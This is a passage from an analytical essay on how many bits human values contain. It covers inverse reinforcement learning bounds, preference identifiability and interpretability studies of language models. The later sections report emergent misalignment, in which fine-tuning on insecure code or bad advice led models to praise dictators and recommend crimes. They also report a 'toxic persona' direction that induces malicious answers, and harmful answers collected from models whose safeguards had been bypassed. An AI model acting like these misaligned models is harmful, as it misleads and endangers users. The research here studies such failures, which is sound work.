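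It is difficult to decide what belongs in F. Hopp, Youk and colleagues found that their pattern for wrongness partly overlapped with patterns for negative emotion and disgust. Researchers should remove the effect of a person's disgust at incest if it only accompanies her judgment, but if the disgust is part of why she thinks incest is wrong, removing it would discard some of the values they are trying to measure. The same problem applies to the early studies that matched their pictures for emotion, and may partly explain why they found so little that was purely moral.

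Even a perfect version of this measurement would cover only the information in a few seconds of brain activity, not what the brain stores in its synapses between judgments. Bartol and colleagues could estimate how much single synapses store because they examined slices of rat brain with an electron microscope. Nobody can yet do this in a living person who can also answer moral questions, such as whether a doctor may break a confidence.

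## How many examples it takes to infer values from behaviour

Nobody can read a person's values from her synapses, so a machine would have to infer them from what she does, says or writes. Researchers call this value learning. Its best-known formal method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner observes someone's actions and looks for a reward function that would make them sensible, rather than starting with one as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

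Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed this problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more briefly than a policy, a rule that gives the action for every situation. If this is true of people, inverse reinforcement learning is a search for a short description of their values.

### From a walk to a reward function

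Suppose a woman takes 25 minutes to walk to work through a park, when the main road would take 15. If only time and scenery matter to her, the park must be worth at least ten extra minutes to her. An observer who also watched her on wet days, or when she was late, could narrow down how much it is worth.

Some ambiguity always remains. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, explains that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, if we double the weights a driver gives to time and scenery, her best route stays the same. A more serious problem is that the observer can mistake the effects of anything he leaves out for her preferences. If roadworks have blocked the main road for months and he doesn't know, he will conclude that she takes the other route for its scenery.

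### What choices leave out

Economists describe what people want in terms of preferences, which specify the option a person chooses from any set. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that preferences aren't enough to define values, because they leave out the reasons for a choice.

One of his examples is a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so get the one with two, even though they understand the rule. A machine given only their choices would infer that they wanted fewer treats.

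Preferences also don't show how people would extend their values to something new. American law used to give landowners control of all the space above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld that decision. A list of landowners' past preferences would not have settled whether planes should be allowed to fly over their land, but someone who knew why people wanted to control their land could see that planes high overhead hardly threatened it.

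Sotala's alternative uses a distinction from reinforcement learning. A state's reward is what it gives now, while its value is the reward one can expect from there onwards. A railway station may offer no reward, but it has a high value for someone about to go on holiday. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person comes to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain would record each concept's value at least partly as a good or bad feeling attached to it. That feeling can change with circumstances. For example, rats normally dislike very salty tastes but like them when short of salt.

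Sotala's account, which he presents as preliminary, resembles Rigoli's account of ultimate values and Millidge's of rewarding concepts. He concentrates on what people like rather than what they want, mainly because he finds it intuitive that a compulsion nobody enjoys matters less. If he is right, a person's values are learned and stored in her head, and her choices are only indirect evidence of them.

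### The bottleneck

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* gives a reason to think behaviour could be enough to infer values after all. Situations may differ in very many ways that could matter to a person, but according to the post, evolution squeezed motivation through a few channels because small genetic changes could then alter behaviour locally. Mathematically, the brain projects a reward vector with n components down to a much smaller number, k, and only those k components drive behaviour, so an observer would have far less to learn. The post suggests the channels in Byrnes's steering subsystem as candidates but doesn't settle on any.

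The post also makes a weak argument that people's inconsistency is a sign of this compression. Someone who scored every option on the same ten scales with fixed weights would treat some very different situations alike, but she would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Contradictions like that need another explanation, such as weights that change with her mood.

The post's main support is a calculation. It uses a formula from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who studied how a machine could learn a task from an expert's demonstrations. They assume that the expert's reward in a state s is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1:

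R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

For a driver, the features might include being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car. Rewards further in the future count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full amount.

Abbeel and Ng's apprentice estimates how much of each feature the expert collects on average, then looks for a policy that collects the same amounts. If it succeeds, its total reward will match the expert's, whatever the weights are. With probability at least 1 − δ, the total falls short by no more than ε if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

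m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

The post sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, (ε(1 − γ))² is one millionth. For k = 10, the formula gives 20 million × ln 400, or about 120 million demonstrations. For k = 1,000, it gives 2 billion × ln 40,000, or about 21 billion, 177 times as many. The post concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, but that learning may be possible if values have few dimensions.

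### Enough is not the same as needed

The formula is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, but not that this many are necessary, so a much smaller number might also work.

If we read the figures as requirements, they would rule out simple values too. An 80-year life contains about 42 million minutes, so even someone who gave a new demonstration every minute from birth would give far fewer than 120 million. Yet within a few months, people learn a lot about what their friends care about.

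The figures are also high because the post mistakenly describes ε = 0.1 as a tolerance of 10 per cent. But ε is measured on the scale of total reward, which can reach 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, so an ε of 0.1 is only 0.1 per cent of the maximum. A tolerance of 10 per cent requires ε = 10, which lowers the figures to about 12,000 and 2.1 million.

Even the gap between those two numbers comes mostly from the method of proof. The apprentice has to estimate k averages. By a standard inequality, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than τ, after suitable scaling, is at most

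2k × e^(−2τ²m),

which is where the logarithm in the formula comes from. Abbeel and Ng then combine the k errors into a straight-line distance, as if measuring the diagonal of a box. The diagonal can be √k times as long as the longest side, so each average has to be √k times more precise. Precision is expensive, because halving an error takes four times as many demonstrations, and this step multiplies the total by k.

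Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, avoid that step by requiring the weights to be positive and add up to one. The error in the total reward then can't be larger than the worst error in any single feature, so the number of features appears only inside the logarithm. They believe the improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

| Demonstrations that suffice (γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05) | 10 features | 1,000 features | Ratio |
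|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, within 0.1% of the maximum reward | 120 million | 21 billion | 177 |
| Abbeel and Ng, within 10% | 12,000 | 2.1 million | 177 |
| Syed and Schapire, within 10%, with no other errors | 11,000 | 19,000 | 1.8 |

Under the better bound, multiplying the number of features by 100 less than doubles the number of demonstrations required. This kind of learning doesn't depend on the bottleneck, though the bottleneck may exist.

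In practice, learners can need far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested their algorithm on a grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which gave rewards. With 64 features and a 10 per cent tolerance, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations, but a few were enough to bring the learner close to the expert. They also drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm recognisably imitated all five, although Abbeel and Ng chose the final policies by inspection.

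### Who supplies the features

These were small tasks, and the researchers had given the apprentice the features that might matter. With human values, finding the features may take most of the effort. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats identifying the relevant values and estimating how people rank them as separate problems. It also notes that the rewards machines learn from behaviour generally have no explicit link to particular human values.

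A single feature can also take many bits to describe, just as a language model can have one direction for "elephant" that doesn't itself describe elephants. An observer who already had a feature for "how good this is" could set k to 1 and would have almost nothing left to learn, however complex that feature was. The calculation therefore can't distinguish simple values from complex ones represented by a few features. A reply in the post's discussion accepted that each dimension could have a high description length, "but not arbitrarily high".

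The number of examples a machine needs also depends on how it represents the world. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, gave simulated agents 50 short descriptions of actions. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose one of ten actions and received a score based on people's ratings. Each agent also had a fixed table of which actions resembled each other. If the table matched human judgments, an agent that lost points for stealing sweets could infer that similar acts were bad without trying them. Agents with more human-like tables learned faster and chose fewer bad actions, and this held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

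Even with more examples, Abbeel and Ng's apprentice can match the expert without finding her reward function. A machine that copied the woman's walk through the park would serve her well without inferring whether she liked trees or hated traffic. But if somebody cut the trees down, the best route for her would depend on which was true.

### The chess player who wants to lose

People also make mistakes, so a value learner has to infer what someone wants while also inferring how well she pursues it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows how difficult this is. In its example, an observer knows a person's whole policy, π, and can predict everything she will do. He has to split π into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all her biases. The only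 requirement is that p(R) = π.

Every possible reward function passes this test, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π. Using Occam's razor to choose the pair with the shortest description doesn't rule out absurd pairs, since some of them are very short. In one, the person wants nothing and her planner carries out π. In another, she is rewarded for doing whatever π prescribes, and her planner takes the largest immediate reward. Both descriptions consist of π plus a few instructions, and no pair can be much shorter, because any pair that fits can be used to generate π.

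Reversing what a person wants adds very little to the description either. Take a woman who loses at chess because she overlooks threats. Either of these explains all her moves:

- She wants to win, and she plays the move that looks best for getting what she wants.
- She wants to lose, and she plays the move that looks worst for getting what she wants.

Suppose she thinks taking a pawn is worth 3 points towards winning and retreating is worth 1. If she wants to win and picks the highest score, she takes the pawn. If she wants to lose, the scores become −3 and −1, and she also takes the pawn if she picks the lowest score. Either way, she fails to notice the bishop and loses her queen. Watching more games wouldn't show an observer which explanation is right, because both predict the same move every time, but a machine that believed she wanted to lose would help her lose.

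Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the right pair is longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one study, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This is a conjecture, and I think it is the weakest part of the argument. A person's desires and habits of thought produce her policy, which is complicated too. If "she wants to win but overlooks threats" is the shortest way to generate her moves, then the absurd pairs, which must generate the same moves, can't be much shorter. Occam's razor might then rank the right pair near the top. But it would still be poor at distinguishing that pair from its reversal, which differs only by a couple of minus signs.

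One could make a similar complaint about physics, since a physicist could put the whole history of the universe into its starting conditions, and the laws would then explain nothing. The division between laws and starting conditions would matter less to someone who only wanted to predict what happens. But a value learner has to separate a person's values from her mistakes, so that it can serve what she wants without repeating those mistakes.

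The result also means that even a complete record of behaviour doesn't determine how many bits it takes to describe a person's values. In the pair where the person wants nothing, the planner contains all the information about her behaviour and the reward function has almost no length. In the pair where she is rewarded for following π, the reward function contains all that information and the planner has almost no length.

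### Assumptions that narrow the answer

People solve this problem every day. Most people watching the chess player would agree that she wanted to win. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a machine would need those assumptions too. Asking her what she wants helps only if we assume that she knows and is telling the truth.

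Later researchers have worked out what we can infer under various assumptions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a model of preferences identifiable if unlimited data from it would let us infer a reward function that leads to the same behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a stronger result, from van der Laan and colleagues in 2026: we can identify the reward function exactly if we already know a way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every state. In the chess example, we might assume that moving at random has an expected reward of zero for her in every position. But we also have to know how she turns rewards into choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that with the wrong model of her decisions, the calculation still produces a definite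 reward function, but it may not be hers.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption that people always behave the same way. It studies people who are still learning, and assumes less about them than earlier work that treated them as nearly optimal or as greedy learners. This seems promising for the chess player. If she loses less often after a year of practice, she was probably trying to win all along, provided that practice tends to bring people closer to what they want.

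We are also uncertain about what she believes. She may have lost her queen because she misremembered how bishops move. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an agent might do in new conditions when, as here, its behaviour fits several models of the world. Each of these methods adds assumptions of the kind Mindermann and Armstrong said were necessary, so none of this work refutes them.

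### Looking for the elbow

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* also proposes a test. Researchers would ask someone to compare pairs of options that involve her values, fit a model to her first N answers, and see how well it predicted the rest. If her values have few dimensions, the predictions should improve quickly and then level off, producing an elbow in a graph of accuracy against N. For values with k dimensions, the post predicts an elbow somewhere between about k log k and k² comparisons, and gives N ≈ 150 for k = 10.

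For k = 10, however, k log k is 23 (with natural logarithms) and k² is 100, so 150 lies outside the range. Such formulas leave out constant factors, so 150 doesn't quite contradict them, but it is a guess. For k = 1,000, the same expressions give about 7,000 and a million.

Nobody seems to have run the test. The largest collection of moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a self-driving car should spare. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* reports that it had collected over 30 million responses from more than three million people by October 2017. That averages about ten answers per person, far too few to show an elbow at 150 for any one person.

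Researchers can still predict individual choices from such data by assuming that people resemble one another. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* describes a model that does this by assuming that the weights people give to moral considerations follow a bell curve. The paper proposes a neural network that doesn't need this assumption but generally needs more data. The position of an elbow would therefore depend partly on the assumptions built into the model.

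The position of the elbow would also depend on the questions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) discusses programs that choose each comparison to be as informative as possible. This should make the elbow appear at fewer examples, though the paper warns that the assumptions behind these programs may not hold for moral preferences. If every question compared two kidney patients who differed only in age, health and number of children, the answers could hardly reveal a fourth dimension.

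An elbow could also appear because people are inconsistent. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) describes a study in which participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, and sometimes changed their answers when the same pair came up in a later session. If someone changes her answer to a tenth of the questions when she sees them again, no model can predict her later answers perfectly, and accuracy will level off even if her values have a thousand dimensions. Researchers would have to repeat questions to find out how much of the levelling off was due to inconsistency.

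A well-designed test could still put an upper limit on how much information a model needs about a particular person. Each comparison is a choice between two options, so 150 answers supply at most 150 bits. If a model could use those answers to predict nearly all of someone's other stable answers, it would have needed no more than 150 bits about her in particular. Everything else it used, including what cruelty is and that nearly everyone dislikes it, would have been in the model before the first question.

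## What language models show about the size of values

Any program that could predict someone's moral choices from 150 answers would already need to contain a lot of knowledge about people. Language models contain such knowledge, and we know exactly how big they are. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and everything it has learned is in its weights, or parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with 8 billion weights, at eight bits each, fits into 8 gigabytes. Researchers can also do experiments on it that would be impossible on a person. They can measure the activity of every part, delete 100,000 chosen weights, ask the same moral question again, and then restore the weights.

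### Forty directions, four or ten

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of a few thousand numbers, called activations. A direction combines these numbers into one score by multiplying each by a fixed amount and adding the results. If a few of these scores could predict what people prefer, preferences would have few dimensions, at least for someone who already had the knowledge stored in the model.

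Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for these directions in 550,000 pairs of chatbot answers, where a person or another AI model had marked one answer in each pair as better. The researchers subtracted the activations for the worse answer from those for the better one, then applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The smaller of their two main models has 2,048 such directions, and they tested the first 100.

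The first direction picked the better answer in 73.5 per cent of cases on a standard test, about as often as a scoring model trained for the purpose (73.3 per cent). Later directions were more specialised. Direction 9, for example, picked the more entertaining answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary scoring model. Most of the directions that did well came before number 40.

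That doesn't mean people's preferences have forty dimensions. Principal component analysis puts the directions with the most variation first, so we would expect the useful ones to come early. Luo and colleagues also picked the best of 100 directions for each quality using the same test they used to score it, which inflates the reported scores. Most of the qualities, such as humour and friendliness, have little to do with right and wrong.

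Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, reports an even smaller number, four principal components. The experiment compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter model, one trained only to predict text and one tuned to give answers people like. For 80 pairs of answers, Chaudhury copied activations from the tuned version into the untuned one and measured how far this shifted it towards the answers people preferred. Copying the middle layers had the largest effect. Copying only four principal components of one layer had slightly more effect than copying all of that layer's activations (161.6 against 160.3 on the paper's scale).

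Those four components account for about 15 per cent of the variance according to the text, but a table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986, so it is unclear how much variation they leave out. If the lower figure is right, most of what varies in that layer is unrelated to which answer people prefer. Either way, the experiment measures only the difference between two versions of one small model. The untuned version may already have been able to distinguish good answers from bad ones, in which case tuning only had to change which kind it produced.

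In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) asked a language model for reasons to choose each side of everyday moral dilemmas, and had it condense the reasons into ten named dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony, efficiency and privacy. Another model turned each option into a list of 4,096 numbers, and the researchers found a direction in the space of these lists for each dimension.

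The ten dimensions explain 15.1 per cent of the variance between options. The best possible ten directions would explain about a quarter, so the ten dimensions achieve 57.8 per cent of the maximum. Much of the variance that even the best ten would leave unexplained probably has no moral importance, such as the difference between an option about a school and one about a hospital.

A better test is whether the ten dimensions predict what people choose. In an experiment, 450 participants each made 20 choices between actions. For the 153 who gave no other feedback, a model restricted to the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices 8.1 percentage points more accurately than a model restricted to ten random directions. It was also at least as accurate as a model that used the ten principal components. Its accuracy was still rising as the number of choices approached 20, with no sign of an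 elbow. This is hardly evidence against the bottleneck post, which predicts an elbow at about 150 choices.

Recording a person's position on each of the ten dimensions in five steps would take about 23 bits. But one of the dimensions is "moral integrity", which the model described in terms of honesty and personal ethics. A reader who didn't know what honesty was couldn't interpret a high score on it.

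### Bad advice that spreads

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of examples, has produced striking evidence for a single moral direction. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when answering questions unrelated to code, which the team called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

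The share of bad answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that they made up 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on bad advice about health, law, money or car maintenance had the same effect as training it on bad code. A model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They identified the ten features, out of 2.1 million,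 that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour.

The strongest of the ten features responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona". The original model gave malicious answers when they added this feature's direction to its activations, and subtracting the direction from a misaligned model's activations suppressed such answers. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, got similar results in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates such features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

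Nadaf tested whether such a direction exists before any bad training takes place. A model with 14 billion parameters wrote an answer, then read it twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations came from the description. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, sport and code. In each field, four directions out of a possible 5,120 captured the main differences. The sets of directions from the four fields overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

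Blocking these shared directions during training on bad advice reduced the model's misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model made up to 45 per cent of its answers misaligned. However, when they were blocked only after training on bad advice, just over a third of the misalignment disappeared. The model trained with these directions blocked also failed to learn the bad advice itself, so they may be needed to depict any reckless speaker.

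Training a model to write bad code can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that training reaches this general solution more easily than the narrow one, in which the model behaves badly only on the trained task. The paper also reports that, of several training schedules tried on risky financial advice, none taught a model the advice equally well while keeping it much better behaved elsewhere. One explanation is that "act like a villain" is a shorter change than "act like a villain, but only when someone asks about money". The first change is short only for a model that has already learned what villains do from thousands of stories.

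Wang and colleagues found further evidence that the change is easy to specify. They produced it with reinforcement learning, which scored each of the model's answers but gave it no examples to copy. A score contains much less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training draws on something already in the model.

But a single quantity doesn't explain all the bad conduct in these results. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did lead to factual errors. Zhang and colleagues stress that the damage is uneven. In one example, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question.

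A direction that separates villains from helpful assistants also leaves most hard moral questions open. A doctor can break a patient's confidence to protect someone else, or keep it, without acting like a villain. Both choices may score equally well on such a direction. We would need other information to predict which one a particular person would think was right, so being a cartoon villain might be much simpler than being good.

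### One direction for elephants

The commenter in the 2026 discussion who thought values had few dimensions based this view on emergent misalignment. The commenter argued that if one or a few directions can control everything from bad code to support for Hitler, a model's understanding of morality must lie in an extremely small part of its activation space. Presumably, then, morality has a compact structure in the text the model learned from. The commenter also saw a possible benefit, since a model trained to be good in many respects might become good in others.

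The reply was that a model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but an alien could not learn what elephants are from that direction alone. Such a direction is like a page number in an encyclopedia, which is equally short whether the article is one paragraph or fifty pages.

The first commenter admitted to being "a bit glib" and agreed that the direction only places things on a scale. On this revised view, the model's idea of goodness is in the weights that the direction acts on, which connect goodness to everything else the model has learned about. This resembles Beren Millidge's picture of values as approval attached to learned concepts. The size of values then depends on the number of these connections, which we can't learn from the direction itself.

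We can state the disagreement in terms of K(V | W), with all of Nadaf's model as the world model W. One direction in the model is 5,120 numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 82,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. We could shorten this by describing how to find the direction instead of listing its numbers, since the instructions (have the model read the same answers after two descriptions of the speaker, then subtract one set of activations from the other) fit in a paragraph.

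If the direction settled every moral question, K(V | W) would be tiny. But a W of this kind has learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people admire and condemn. The description of values would be short because it refers to what W has already learned, just as "whatever the elders approve of" can describe a village child's values by referring to what the elders think.

It would be hard to measure how much moral information the weights contain by comparing the model with one trained only on neutral facts, because it is hard to imagine what text the second model would be trained on. Words like "cruel", "generous" and "stingy" describe people and judge them at the same time, and a history book without them would leave out much of what happened.

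The first commenter still expected values to have few dimensions. The commenter guessed that if we rated every possible action for goodness and applied principal component analysis, fewer than ten components might explain 95 per cent of the variance. The first component would be generic goodness, and the others would be increasingly subtle variations on it.

Nobody has made such a list of actions, but researchers have tested a related idea. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found a direction for each of six moral foundations, including care, fairness and loyalty. The six directions were distinct but somewhat related, with an average similarity of 0.26 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

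The experiment then looked at dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. The directions for those two foundations partly made up the dilemma's direction, accounting for 2.7 times as much of it as the directions for a mismatched pair did. But most of the variance in the dilemma's direction was specific to the conflict. How a model represents loyalty and fairness separately therefore doesn't fully determine how it represents a choice between them, which is evidence against the idea that six scores can capture all of morality. We might also expect this result if Ross's duties each needed more than a fixed weight.

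### Eight gigabytes

The same commenter bases the eight-gigabyte limit on the size of a model's weights. Some fairly capable models have only 8 billion parameters, yet they contain a decent approximation of goodness, along with several languages, a lot of science and the plots of many novels.

This is a good argument, because any working program gives an upper limit on description length, and the software that runs the weights adds very little to their 8 gigabytes. Such a model also produces answers in seconds, unlike the hundred-state machine that re-runs evolution. The limit holds whether values have one dimension or a thousand.

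Smaller models might lower the limit. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) tested 14 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Each model was shown pairs of short phrases, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and asked which standard distinguished them: morality, prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence. Given five example sentences, every model agreed with human annotators on 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts. The smallest model would fit into about one gigabyte at eight bits per parameter. But telling a moral question from one of etiquette is much easier than answering it well, and the test included only phrases that at least four of five annotators judged the same way.

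The limit therefore depends on what counts as a decent approximation. Suppose a model agrees with a particular person in 95% of yes-or-no cases, and its mistakes follow no pattern. Correcting them takes about 0.29 bits per case, so a million cases would need roughly 290,000 more bits, or 36 kilobytes, which is negligible next to 8 gigabytes. The mistakes could still matter a great deal if a powerful AI acted on them, because values can be fragile even if they take little information to describe. And no list of corrections can cover every situation that might come up.

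Eight gigabytes is also a very generous upper limit on the size of human values. It equals 6.4 × 10¹⁰ bits, about twice what a person could learn in a century at Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second. If that rate is right, it already sets a tighter limit on the learned part of a person's values. The model's size is more informative about machines, since it shows that a computer can hold a usable approximation of human values in an ordinary amount of storage.

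### Looking for the moral weights

To estimate the size of a model's values from the size of the model, we would need to know what fraction of its weights deal with goodness. The commenter wanted somebody to measure this. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the closest result. It looked for the weights a model needs to produce harmful answers.

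The researchers collected harmful answers from models whose safeguards they had bypassed, and estimated how much less likely those answers would become if each weight were individually set to zero. They did the same for harmless tasks. Then they deleted the weights that mattered most for the harmful answers, except those that also mattered a lot for the harmless tasks.

Deleting 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights greatly reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers used tricks to stop the model from refusing. Most other abilities remained largely intact, though the models followed instructions less well and refused some harmless requests. In a model with 14 billion parameters, that is 70,000 to 140,000 weights, or about 0.6 to 1.1 million bits at eight bits each. Weights identified from one kind of harm, such as writing malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

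A million bits is not the size of the model's values. Orgad and colleagues say that these weights are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient, and a model stops working if only those weights are kept. They are like the cable of a supermarket till, which every sale depends on although it contains no prices. Without these weights, the models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, so that knowledge must be at least partly elsewhere.

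To study the judgments themselves, Liga and colleagues identified ten attention heads in each model that affected its moral answers. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. Disabling these ten removed a fifth to a quarter of the models' preference for the better version of a phrase. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard collection of moral test questions, it removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between how the models judged acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Disabling ten random heads removed only 1 to 3 per cent.

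However, these heads are not specific to moral judgments. They contributed about the same share when the models judged rudeness, recklessness, ugliness or poor reasoning. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the other pairs was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. They also contributed as much for some phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody has done anything wrong.

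Young and Dungan's conclusion that morality is everywhere in the brain, and may also be nowhere, seems to apply to language models too. If a model uses the same weights to judge a theft and a rude remark, there is no correct way to divide them between morality and etiquette. Counting all the shared weights as moral would give a very different fraction from counting none of them. The models do contain something specifically moral, but it seems to have little influence on their verdicts. When Liga and colleagues removed or exchanged the direction that carries the category "moral" in eight models, the preference for the better version of a moral pair fell by only 2 to 11 per cent in seven of them.

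### Understanding values and acting on them

A model can contain a good description of human values without following them. People who write about AI risk disagree about how useful such a description is.

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem facing a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has a word for happiness, so the programmer would have to define it, and then define every term in the definition, down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. Bostrom thought writing out a complete goal this way was hopelessly out of reach.

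Language models have made much of that work unnecessary, because they learn what "happiness" means from how people use the word. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, trained on human feedback, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Anthropic then trained a model to be harmless using a short list of principles in plain English, without human labels identifying harmful answers. The list is a practical example of a short description that relies on how much the model has already learned.

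Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models now understand human values well enough to change how we see the alignment problem. Others have since claimed that nearly all discussion of AI risk before 2022 assumed that nobody could convey human values to a computer. Some evidence supports Barnett's premise that models understand human values. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that they distinguish the moral foundations in much the way people do. This pattern emerges when a model learns to predict text, before anyone trains it to behave well.

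Yudkowsky replied that understanding was never the hard part. He had expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out what people want, and worried about whether it would want the same things. Bostrom's account partly supports him. Bostrom also expected an AI to understand its programmers' intentions eventually, but warned that they couldn't wait for this because by then it would resist having its goals changed. The timing has turned out differently, since today's models understand a good deal about human values while developers can still retrain them.

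The success of short instructions doesn't refute Yudkowsky's thesis that values are complex. As stated on Arbital, the thesis doesn't apply to an AI that can get the missing information from people, and a language model has already learned it from their writing. A few pages of principles would be useless to a program that had never read anything else.

Emergent misalignment shows that a model can retain knowledge of moral rules and still act against them. A model that recommends robbing a bank still contains the knowledge that robbery is wrong, and may need it to play a villain convincingly. Wang and colleagues found references to a "bad boy persona" in the written reasoning of some models they trained with reinforcement learning. Similarly, the patients with damage to the vmPFC could still state moral rules but didn't always respond to them in the usual way.

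The misaligned models also recovered quickly. After 6,000 examples of insecure code had corrupted one model, fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all its bad answers. Nobody could learn what people value from 120 pieces of code, so the model must have had that information throughout, and the examples only changed whether it used it.

This is both encouraging and worrying for alignment, because a little information may be enough to direct a model towards human values or away from them. For example, adding the toxic persona direction produces malicious answers and subtracting it suppresses them, so the two interventions differ only in sign.

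Quick recovery on familiar questions also doesn't show how a model would extend those values to unfamiliar ones, which was the worry behind Kaj Sotala's example of the AI and the cow.
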